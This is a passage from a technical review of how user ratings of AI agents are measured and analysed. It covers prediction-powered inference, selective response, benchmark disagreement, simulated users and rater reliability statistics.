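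| Change to the agent | Difference, ratings only | Difference, PULSE | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| Hidden plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

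The intervals were about 40% narrower on average, and three differences became statistically significant instead of one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters more to users than changes to the software around it.

The predictions seem too weakly correlated with the ratings to have helped this much. With plenty of unrated sessions and the best possible weight on the predictions, the interval should shrink to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of its original width, where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. A correlation of .29 makes it only about 4% narrower. A 40% reduction requires a correlation of .8, and the 65% reduction in the plan experiment requires about .94. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between experiments to how well the model explained the ratings in each, but they don't explain how a model with an overall correlation of .29 could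 do so well in two of them.

One possibility is that the forest was trained on the same ratings it was predicting. Random forests fit their training data very closely, so their predictions for those sessions would look much better than for new ones. Chen and colleagues tested the forest's accuracy on sessions it wasn't trained on, but they don't say whether they did the same when they calculated the intervals. The results for logistic regression, a simpler model that can't memorise ratings as easily, fit this explanation. It had a correlation of .24 and narrowed the intervals by 3% to 6%, roughly what the formula predicts.

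If the true improvement were only 4%, the results for Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor and for the visible plan would no longer be statistically significant. The result for GPT-5 would still be significant, as it already was with the ratings alone.

### The users who don't rate

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, as they would if users were chosen at random to give ratings. This assumption fails under *selective response*, when the people who answer differ from those who don't. If the 5% who rate an agent give it 4.07 stars on average and everyone else would have given it 3.5, the true average is about 3.5, even if the interval around 4.07 is narrow.

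Chen and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. The only sizeable difference was in the number of messages, with a rank-biserial correlation of .32. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen rated session would have more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. The correlations for the other features were around .1 or less. They conclude that people who rate tend to be more engaged or more talkative, but that silent users probably run into similar problems.

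This is some reassurance, but the comparison can't include what matters most, the ratings silent users would have given. Two developers might send the same number of polite messages and push the same code, but one might rate the agent because she is delighted while the other doesn't bother because the result was mediocre. Their sessions would look identical on all 15 features. The method corrects the model's errors using only rated sessions, so it wouldn't detect if the model overestimated silent users' ratings.

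The earlier example, with average predictions of 4.0 and 3.8, is suspicious for the same reason. If the raters really had been chosen at random, the two averages should differ only by chance. With 150 rated sessions and predictions that typically vary by 0.4 stars, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 would suggest that the raters weren't a random sample, so the confidence interval would not be valid.

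Selective response matters less when a company is only comparing two agents, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out. But the agent itself may affect who responds. If users of GPT-5 did give up sooner, as Chen and colleagues suspect, some of the most disappointed may have left without rating it, in which case its true average would be even lower than the estimate.

### Disagreements with coding benchmarks

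Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, by matching types of work in OpenHands with seven benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users preferred Claude for four of the seven types of work. The disagreement was largest for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users.

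In the older comparison, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, differences in benchmark scores and differences in ratings had a correlation of .66 across the seven types of work. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation (−.18 in their table, −.11 in their text). However, the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of numbers in the table is about +.30. It is about −.35 without the tasks on continuous integration, which means automatically testing each change to a program.

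This correlation is weak evidence either way, because it depends so heavily on one type of work and some types had as few as 35 ratings. The overall result is more reliable. Users rated GPT-5 lower even though it did better on most of the benchmarks, so a company that had looked only at the benchmarks would probably have picked the model its users liked less.

### Language models in place of the user

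A company with no ratings can have a language model play the user. In the PersonaCUABench benchmark, Li and colleagues gave a model 44 characters to play. The model wrote each request in character, answered the agent's questions and then rated the character's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Across nine agents and 74 tasks, average ratings ranged from 3.10 for older users to 3.59 for experts.

Two human annotators then rated 990 of the results. Each matched the simulated user's rating exactly only about 37% of the time, but they came within one point 78% and 80% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was .37 for one annotator and .44 for the other. Both agreed more with a separate copy of the model that judged the sessions from outside (.52 and .60).

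This doesn't mean that the outside judge is better at estimating satisfaction, because the annotators were also outsiders, judging the satisfaction of people who don't exist. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much agreement to expect. Outsiders can differ a lot. In *On the Reliability of User-Centric Evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), 124 crowd workers made 1,053 judgements of 200 conversations, and their satisfaction ratings were only moderately reliable even after averaging. The paper questions evaluations that depend on a single annotator or a language model.

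The simulated users had one advantage over the outside judge: their ratings better distinguished successful sessions from failed ones on tasks where the agent had to do something on a website. Li and colleagues measured how often a successful session would get a higher rating than a failed one, with .5 expected by chance. The simulated users scored .62, or .76 after they had seen what had changed on the site, compared with .56 for the outside judge. But the simulated user also knew the original instruction on which the automatic check was based, including details it may never have mentioned to the agent.

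Before they saw the site, the simulated users believed that the agent had done the job in 56% of failed sessions. After they saw it, this fell to 27%, and their average satisfaction with failed sessions fell from 3.55 to 2.39. In some of these "failures", the user had asked the agent to stop. Even so, a rating given at delivery partly measures whether the user believes the agent's account of its work, and this may also be true of real operators' ratings.

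Simulated users can also give ratings that are far too high. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an AI assistant. Both groups rated the assistant's suggestions from 0 to 2 for detail, practicality and variety, and other people also rated the simulated users' conversations.

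| Who rated | Whose conversations | Detail | Practicality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| Simulated users | Their own | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Outside annotators | The simulated users' | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.61 |

Inflated ratings explain only part of the gap between people and simulated users, because the two groups had different conversations and the people talked to a wider range of assistants. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they cover the same conversations. The simulated users still gave higher ratings than the annotators, by 0.12 to 0.29 points on a two-point scale.

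The simulated users were also unrealistically polite. They gave the assistant positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and promised to follow its advice in 95.6%. The human users gave no feedback in 71.7% of their conversations and promised to follow the advice in only 13.6%. A predictor that relied on the sentiment of messages, as PULSE partly does, would learn very little from users who are almost always polite.

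The language models that judged OpenHands sessions gave lower ratings than the real users did, while Wang and colleagues' simulated users gave higher ratings than human annotators. No standard correction therefore exists for a language model's ratings, and a company needs at least some ratings from real users to find out whether its model's are too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference can then use the real ratings to correct for a model that rates too high by a constant amount. But the simulated users gave full marks for practicality in 99.7% of conversations, and scores that vary so little can't help distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

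## How much of a rating reflects the agent

Ratings can help a company choose between agents only to the extent that they vary because the agents do. To find out how much of the variation comes from the agents, researchers can treat each rating as a sum of five terms:

$$X_{aor} = \mu + A_a + O_o + (AO)_{ao} + E_{aor}$$

where $X_{aor}$ is the rating that operator $o$ gives agent $a$ on occasion $r$. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, use the same five terms for medical measurements, with patients in place of agents.

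The *general mean*, $\mu$, is the average rating over all agents and operators. The *agent's effect*, $A$, is the agent's average rating over everyone who might use it, minus the general mean. The *operator's effect*, $O$, is the average rating an operator gives across all agents, minus the general mean. It may be positive if she is lenient, or negative if she is strict.

The *operator-by-agent effect*, $AO$, is her particular reaction to one agent. For example, she may consistently like an agent that explains every step, while other operators find it tiresome. The *remainder*, $E$, is everything else, including the task, her mood at the time and the rounding of her opinion to a whole star.

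The developer's four stars for the login page might be 3.6 for the general mean, plus 0.5 because the agent is good, minus 0.4 because she is strict, plus 0.6 because the agent suits her, and minus 0.3 because she was in a hurry. Many other sums come to four, so a researcher can't work out the terms from one rating, but with many ratings can estimate how much each term varies.

### A worked example

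Suppose operators rate several agents from 1 to 5, and the terms have these variances:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.30 | 20% |
| Operator | 0.40 | 27% |
| Operator-by-agent | 0.20 | 13% |
| Remainder | 0.60 | 40% |
| Total | 1.50 | 100% |

The numbers are invented. If the terms are unrelated, their variances add to the variance of the ratings, so a fifth of the variation in this example reflects the agents.

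Ratings are a little more reliable when they are used only to rank agents, provided that every operator rates every agent. An operator who takes half a star off every agent's rating doesn't change their order, so the operator variance cancels. An operator's reactions to particular agents don't cancel, because they raise some ratings and lower others.

Averaging ratings divides each term in the error variance by the number of independent values averaged, which can differ between terms. If four operators each rate an agent five times, the variance of the remainders is divided by 20, but the variance of the operators' particular reactions to the agent is divided only by four. If each agent has its own operators, as when a company randomly assigns users to different versions, differences in operators' strictness no longer cancel when agents are compared, so they also count as error.

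| Who rates | Operator | Operator-by-agent | Remainder | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator rates every agent once | cancels | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) = 0.27 |
| Twenty operators rate every agent once | cancels | 0.20 / 20 = 0.01 | 0.60 / 20 = 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88 |
| Four operators rate every agent five times | cancels | 0.20 / 4 = 0.05 | 0.60 / 20 = 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.08) = 0.79 |
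| Each agent has its own twenty operators, who rate it once | 0.40 / 20 = 0.02 | 0.20 / 20 = 0.01 | 0.60 / 20 = 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06) = 0.83 |

Every design except the single operator collects 20 ratings per agent, so differences in reliability among them come only from who gives the ratings. Recruiting more operators is better than asking the same ones again. Even if the four operators rated the agents indefinitely, the 0.05 from their particular reactions would remain, and reliability could never exceed 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. The figure of 0.79 is also optimistic if each operator gives all five ratings of an agent in one afternoon, because the same bad mood or slow network may affect all of them.

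Having every operator rate every agent also helps. With separate groups, each agent would need 30 operators to reach a reliability of 0.88, since 1.20 / 30 = 0.04. For five agents, that means 150 operators instead of 20. But each of the 20 has to do five times as much work, and her experience with one agent may change what she expects of the next. Researchers can give each operator the agents in a random order so that the order doesn't consistently favour one agent.

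Even with a reliability of 0.88, two similar agents can be hard to tell apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, gives the smallest detectable difference between two systems as 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. With an error variance of 0.04, that is about 0.55 stars. To detect a difference of 0.2 stars, a company would need about 154 operators to rate both agents.

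### Estimating the variances

In a real study, researchers don't know the variances in advance. If 20 operators rate every agent once, the agents' average ratings should have a variance of about 0.34. The researchers can estimate from the operators' disagreements that about 0.04 of this is error, and subtract it to get a variance of about 0.30 for the agents themselves.

One rating of each agent by each operator isn't enough to separate the operator-by-agent effect from the remainder. An operator who gives an agent a surprisingly low rating may dislike the agent or may have had a bad day. The ratings show only that the two variances add up to 0.80. The researcher can use that sum to calculate the reliability of 20 operators rating once each, but not of four operators rating five times each. The reliability of the four would be 0.60 if the whole 0.80 came from the operator-by-agent effect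 and 0.88 if it all came from the remainder. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs of each test for the same reason. A study of people can split the remainder further by asking them to rate the same work on three occasions.

The number of agents also matters, because with only five, the variance between them is estimated from just five averages. In a study of 20 operators and five agents, an estimated reliability of 0.88 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.99, even if the researchers knew the error variance exactly.

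### Intraclass correlation

Santhanam and Shaikh used two versions of the intraclass correlation, one that falls when raters differ in strictness and one that doesn't. For studies in which the same raters judge everything, Liljequist and colleagues define them as:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_O^2 + \sigma_{AO}^2 + \sigma_E^2} \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AO}^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

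Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one term. In the worked example, agreement is 0.30 / 1.50 = 0.20 and consistency is 0.30 / 1.10 = 0.27. When consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the raters probably differ in strictness, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both.

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies a guideline by Koo and Li to measurements of patients' arms. Under this guideline, an intraclass correlation below 0.5 indicates poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. In the example, a single rating therefore has poor reliability, but the average of 20 operators' ratings has good reliability. An intraclass correlation means little unless the researcher specifies whether it describes one rating or an average, and whether it measures agreement or consistency.

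In *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on which intraclass correlation formula to use when patients answer the same questionnaire twice.

### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. It compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree if their ratings had nothing to do with what they were rating:

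$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 marks are 0, they would often agree by chance. If the 20 marks were paired at random, about 44% of pairs would differ. Meg and Owen differed on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or about 0.10.

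For stars, a researcher can count each disagreement as the square of the gap, so that one star against five counts 16 times as much as four against five. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5, and alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.85 with squared gaps. In such a small dataset, one item can also change alpha a lot. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, found that leaving out an item that had received a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4 raised the 0.74 to 0.86.

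Hughes also shows that alpha with squared gaps is the intraclass correlation for a simpler model, in which strictness is part of the remainder. Alpha would therefore be about 0.2 for the invented ratings. Alpha has the practical advantage of allowing for missing ratings, which are common when operators choose what to rate.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer Krippendorff's alpha to Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they agree. If one operator gives four agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars and another gives the same agents 1, 2, 3 and 4, Cronbach's alpha is 1, but Krippendorff's is about 0.71.

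Both figures are correct. If the company only wants to rank those four agents, 0.71 understates how useful the ratings are, because the two operators rank them identically. If it wants to compare two agents that were each rated by a different operator, the one-star difference between the operators biases the comparison.

### Generalizability theory

The table of designs applies *generalizability theory*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory splits error by source, such as raters, tasks or occasions, and calls these sources *facets*. Researchers first estimate the variances and then calculate how reliable other designs would be, so a small pilot study can help them decide whether to recruit more operators or set more tasks.

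They also have to decide what to measure. In the worked example it was the agents. But if the company wanted to identify strict operators by having each one rate the same agent once, the operator variance would be the useful part, and reliability would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.60) = 0.33. A single rating in this example distinguishes between operators better than it distinguishes between agents.

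"Generalizability" refers to generalizing from the conditions in a study to the wider set they represent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three ways of prompting a language model as a sample of all the commonly used ways. A researcher who tests agents with 20 professional developers can treat the developers as a sample of professional developers, but probably not of people who have never programmed.

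Variances from one study may not apply to another. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), human raters and two kinds of automatic scorer judged teachers on two tasks. The variance due to strictness was 0.249 on one task and 6.343 on the other. The second figure is about 25 times the first, though it is rough because the statistical model for that task estimated the variance between scenarios as exactly zero. A company that used variances from a study of search robots to plan a study of coding agents could recruit far too few people.

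### Why agreement is not accuracy

As with Cronbach's alpha, high agreement between raters is not evidence of validity, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

*ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) reports that five sessions with the language model graded students' answers with a reliability of 0.93, which would be acceptable for experts grading an important exam. Yet the model graded more harshly than the human grader, and the two differed by an unacceptable amount on 63% of the answers. The human may have been wrong about some of these, but the agreement between sessions isn't evidence that the model was right, because all five sessions shared the same model's tendencies.

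Something similar could happen with operators. If an agent always announces confidently that its code works, most operators may rate it too highly. Their shared error becomes part of the agent's effect, because that effect is the agent's average rating compared with other agents' averages. Suppose some agents sound more confident than others, and this raises the agent variance in the worked example from 0.30 to 0.50. The reliability of the average rating from 20 operators then rises from 0.88 to 0.93, even though the ratings have become a worse guide to the quality of the code.

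Low agreement can occur even when raters are careful. If the operators were so careful and steady that the remainder disappeared, the agreement version of the intraclass correlation would still be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 0.33, because operators differ in strictness and in what they want from an agent. Agreement can also be low because the agents are too similar. If the agents' variance were 0.05 instead of 0.30, consistency would fall from 0.27 to 0.06 with the same operators.

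A better test of carelessness is to have people rate the same work twice. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while those who have different needs should give similar answers, although they may also remember their first answers.

### Coaching agents rated by users, experts and a model

For *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three kinds of rater judge the same conversations. They built five health-coaching agents on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. One mostly gave advice, two mostly asked questions and two mixed questions with recommendations. Each of 31 participants chose a problem, such as too much screen time, and discussed it with all five agents in random order, producing 155 conversations.

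After each conversation, the user rated her overall satisfaction and then answered 19 questions, also on a scale from 1 to 5. They covered the agent's usability, the working relationship, motivation and goal setting. Three professional coaches later read all the transcripts and answered the same 19 questions, and the researchers averaged their answers. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did the same. The intraclass correlations were:

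| Questions about | Experts and users | Experts and model | Users and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Motivation | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Srinivas and colleagues call anything above 0.4 fair agreement, though by Koo and Li's guideline all but the 0.52 would be poor. Srinivas and colleagues don't say which version of the intraclass correlation they used. They conclude that language models are poor substitutes for users on subjective questions but may be useful for more objective ones like goal setting, where the model agreed with users almost as closely as the experts did.

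The model's worst result may well have come simply from reading the rating scale the wrong way round. On whether the agent "failed to recognize a lot of my inputs", its correlation was −0.50 with the experts and −0.39 with the users. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative value can arise by chance, especially in a small sample, but −0.50 over 155 conversations is too low for that. For users, a 5 on this question meant that the agent had failed badly, but the model's instructions told it to give a 5 when a conversation perfectly met the criteria.

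The experts and users agreed little on some questions because even a careful outsider can only guess how a user felt. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.18 on whether the agent had made the user feel confident about changing her behaviour, and 0.50 on whether it had handled her feedback well, which is easier to see in a transcript.

Differences in how strict users were probably lowered the agreement too. Each user rated only her own five conversations, while the experts rated everyone's. A strict user might give all five lower ratings than the experts did, even if she and the experts ranked the agents identically. The researchers could have checked this by subtracting each user's average from her ratings before comparing them with the experts'.

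These correlations are also about conversations, so they don't measure how reliably the users ranked the agents, which could be much higher. If the variances were the same as in the worked example, the average ratings of 31 users would have a reliability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80 / 31), or 0.92.

The users' rankings suggest that people reacted differently to the same agents. The most popular agent, which mixed questions with recommendations, was the first choice of only 42%. Of the users with moderate or extensive experience of chatbots, 29% preferred the agent that mostly gave advice, while none of the less experienced users did. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that experienced users like this style because it is familiar. This would be an operator-by-agent effect, but the percentages imply only seven of 24 experienced users and none of seven less experienced ones. If experience made no difference,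 all seven people who preferred the advice-giving agent would still be in the experienced group about 13% of the time. Each user also talked to each agent only once, so a user who disliked an agent may just have had one bad conversation with it.

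## Why operators rate the same agent differently

Suppose one developer gives a coding agent five stars and another gives it three for much the same work. The first developer may be more generous with stars. The two may have understood the question differently, so that one rated the code and the other the conversation. Or the agent may really have suited the first developer better, perhaps because it asks permission before every change and only that developer likes to be asked.

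Two developers may rate the same agent differently because one is more generous, because one misunderstood the question, or because they want different things. The gap between their ratings looks the same in each case, but a company should respond differently. It can correct for generosity with a statistical adjustment and for misunderstandings with a clearer question. If the developers want different things, there is no error to correct, and adjusting their ratings to agree would discard information about what to build.

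### Leniency, extreme answers and agreement

Scale use can make one agent look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose agents A and B both deserve a 3. A lenient operator adds one star to everything, and a strict operator subtracts one. The lenient operator gives 80% of agent A's ratings, and the strict operator gives 80% of agent B's. The averages are:

$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2 = 3.6 \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.4$$

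Agent A seems to be 1.2 stars better, and more ratings in the same proportions won't change that. Something similar could happen if a company offered a new agent to its most loyal customers first.

Raters can differ by even more than this. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams, four people scored 148 submissions. The harshest gave an average of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36. As a result, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was close to zero, even though the raters' scores for the teams correlated at .35 to .55. All four raters scored every submission, so their differences in strictness cancelled out in comparisons between teams.

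When operators choose what to rate, the simplest remedy is to *centre* their ratings, which means subtracting each operator's average from each of her ratings. The lenient operator in the example gave only 4s and the strict one only 2s, so after centring, every rating is 0 and the agents tie, as they should.

Centring assumes that the agents each operator rated were equally good on average. Suppose instead that both operators are accurate, agent A deserves a 4 and agent B deserves a 2, with ratings split in the same way. The first operator's average is 3.6 because she mostly used the better agent, but centring treats this as leniency. It shrinks the difference between the agents from 2 stars to 1.28, and would remove it entirely if each operator had used only one agent.

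A regression that estimates the operators' leniency and the agents' quality together avoids this problem. In the second example, both operators rate agent A two stars above agent B, so the regression estimates a two-star difference in quality. In the first example, it estimates no difference. The regression can only compare two agents if some operators have rated both, or if a chain of operators with overlapping ratings connects them through other agents.

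Operators can also differ in how far they spread their ratings. One might give two agents a 1 and a 5, while another gives them a 3 and a 4. If a researcher *standardises* the ratings, by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, the two pairs become identical. This is appropriate if the first operator just tends to use the ends of the scale, but if she feels more strongly about the difference between the agents, standardising hides that.

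*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) uses standardised ratings to check its results. It also measures each participant's tendency to agree by the average of their 36 ratings, and their tendency to give extreme answers by the share of 1s and 5s. Neither measure can separate habit from opinion, since someone who really liked everything would also have a high average. Standardising removes differences in level and spread, so it can show whether groups associate the music with different tastes, but not whether one group gives higher ratings overall. The check also had to exclude a participant who gave the same rating every time, and in a satisfaction survey, such a person might be the most satisfied customer.

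Some people tend to agree with any statement, and this needs a different remedy, such as mixing favourable and unfavourable statements, as the System Usability Scale does. A single yes-or-no question, like Alexa's, can't correct for this tendency because there is no oppositely worded question to balance it.

### Rasch models and anchoring vignettes

A *many-facet Rasch model* also estimates raters and the things they rate together, but it treats a rating as a choice between neighbouring answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hate speech. For agents, the same model would be:

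$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that an operator gives $k$ stars, $\theta$ is the agent's quality, $\delta$ is how hard it is to get high marks on the question, $\alpha$ is the operator's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ stars to $k$. If the right-hand side is 1 for the step from four stars to five, five stars are about 2.7 times as likely as four. For an operator whose severity is one unit higher, it is 0 and the two ratings are equally likely.

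Each step between ratings has its own difficulty, so the model doesn't assume that the gap between four and five stars equals the gap between two and three. But *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions assume a rater is equally severe with everyone she rates, in whatever order she rates them. Some also assume that all raters are equally consistent. An operator who is harsh only towards talkative agents would violate the first assumption.

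Sachdeva and Boudol argue that when ratings don't fit the statistical model, researchers should learn something about the question or the raters rather than switch to a more flexible model. They had nine language models rate social media comments. On the question about violence, the steps between answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't consistently mean a more hateful comment. The language models still agreed well on that question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758. When human raters had similar trouble with a five-point question about genocide, the dataset's creators reduced it to two answers.

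All of these adjustments can remove real dissatisfaction as if it were severity. Someone who operates search robots in real rescues may be unhappy with every robot because none is reliable enough for her work. Centring, regression and Rasch models would all treat her low ratings as severity and adjust for it. The adjusted ratings might still rank the robots correctly, but they would no longer show that she found none of them good enough.

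*Anchoring vignettes*, a method from survey research, can help here. Everyone rates the same short description or recording of an agent, as well as the agents they have used. If the rescue worker gives the recording a 2 and most people give it a 3, she is probably strict. If she also gives it a 3, her low ratings of the agents she has used more likely reflect dissatisfaction. The hate speech dataset's scale is based on a comparable set of 70 shared comments, each with more than 200 ratings.

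The method assumes that everyone sees the agent in the vignette as equally good, and that people judge it by the same standard as their own agent. Suppose the vignette is a recording of an agent that asks permission before every change. A novice might find this reassuring and give it a 4, while an expert finds it tedious and gives it a 2. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the novice is a lenient rater and the expert a strict one, and would adjust both people's other ratings to compensate.

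### Different readings of the same question

People who use a rating scale the same way can still interpret the question differently. A novice who agrees that an agent was "helpful" may mean that it explained its steps, while an expert may mean that it finished the job. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives the classic example of the statement "the child cries easily" in questionnaires about childhood depression. A 19-year-old man who cries easily is more likely to be depressed than a six-year-old girl who does.

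A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Researchers usually test this by assuming that each answer depends on an underlying opinion:

$$\text{answer} = \nu + \lambda \times \text{opinion} + \text{error}$$

Here the *loading*, $\lambda$, is how much the answer rises when the opinion improves by one unit, and the *intercept*, $\nu$, is the expected answer when the opinion score is zero. *Configural invariance* requires the same items to cluster together in each group. *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings. It would fail if ratings of "helpful" rose more with satisfaction among novices than among experts. *Scalar invariance* requires equal intercepts as well. It would fail if experts rated helpfulness half a point lower than equally satisfied novices.

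Comparing groups' average scores requires scalar invariance, according to *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), but its questionnaire didn't fully achieve this across countries. Crowdworkers often work as annotators, so the same problem could easily affect ratings of agents.

Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, tested a ten-item questionnaire about how empathetic a system seems. They compared 200 people in mainland China with an earlier English-speaking sample of 200, mostly from Europe. Each person watched a video of one of four systems and answered the questions on sliders from 0 to 100. Of the four, a robot and a voice assistant expressed empathy, while a game app and an office app didn't.

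The questionnaire passed all three tests. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the model's fit was .974 with no constraints, .971 with equal loadings and .964 with equal intercepts. Researchers usually tolerate drops of up to .01. The two samples also gave the empathetic systems similar ratings, although the evidence that the ratings were equal was mostly weak. But the Chinese participants rated the remaining two systems much higher than the other sample did, with medians up to 52 points apart on the items about emotional responsiveness.

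Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest three explanations. Chinese respondents may avoid strong disagreement, as earlier research has found. The two samples came from different recruitment companies, or people in different cultures may really interpret a lack of empathy differently. The study didn't measure how respondents use rating scales, so it can't separate these explanations.

Reluctance to disagree strongly seems unlikely to explain the largest gap, 52 points, by itself. The English median couldn't be below 0, so the Chinese median must have been at least 52, which is past the middle of the scale. Avoiding the low end should move people towards the middle rather than beyond it. The Chinese videos also had new synthetic voices, which may have made the apps seem warmer.

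The invariance tests also can't distinguish a difference in opinion from a difference in how groups use the scale, because they compare items with each other. If one group rates every item 20 points higher out of habit, the pattern of answers stays the same and the habit looks like a difference in opinion. Passing the tests is therefore evidence that no particular question works differently between groups, but the groups may still use the scale differently.

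A related check tests individual questions for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people from different groups answer a question differently even though they should score the same. For example, a researcher could match novices and experts on their answers to the rest of a satisfaction questionnaire, then see whether the novices still rate "helpful" higher. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin et al., 2020) warns that such a difference isn't necessarily bias, so researchers should look for its cause. The agent may really have helped the novices more. A star rating has no other questions to match people on, so this check can't detect whether groups interpret the stars differently.

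Asking people again won't reveal that they interpret the same word differently either. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean polite this week will probably do so next week, and her answers may be perfectly consistent.

Researchers can make ratings easier to compare by defining their terms. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) told participants that "comfortable" driving causes no uneasiness or discomfort and that "natural" driving is the style closest to their own. However, people may not use "natural" that way when they talk about cars.

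Even when a question is clear, people can interpret the agent differently. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) suggests that someone surrounded by alarm about AI may see a chatbot's friendliness as manipulative, while a techno-optimist sees the same behaviour as supportive. This is a theoretical proposal rather than a measurement. If it is right, rewording the question would not resolve the difference, because the two users disagree about the chatbot itself.

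### How much control people want

Some differences in ratings remain because people want different agents. Even people with disabilities who use robots for tasks they can't easily do by hand may not want as much automation as possible. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot for three weeks, either controlling it manually or letting it act autonomously. Autonomy took less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

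*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports that some users preferred strong assistance from a robot even though they didn't feel in control, apparently because the robot was doing what they wanted.

In *Sharing but Not Caring* by Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), people guided a simulated robot through a forest full of toxic waste. They could either switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive, or nudge its planned path while it kept driving. Eleven of 20 people preferred switching in the first experiment, and 10 of 20 did in the second, where they also had to look out for animals. Those who preferred switching often mentioned a greater sense of control, while the others mentioned less effort.

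Average workload and usability were about the same for both methods, so a designer who looked only at averages would miss these preferences. But people with no real preference who picked at random would also split about evenly, and could still think of a reason when asked. Kalliokoski and colleagues could have tested this by having people try both methods again and checking whether they chose the same one.

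A trait called *locus of control* might explain the wish for control. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions, while those with an external locus attribute more to luck, fate or powerful people. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, tested whether this trait affects how people work with a remotely operated robot.

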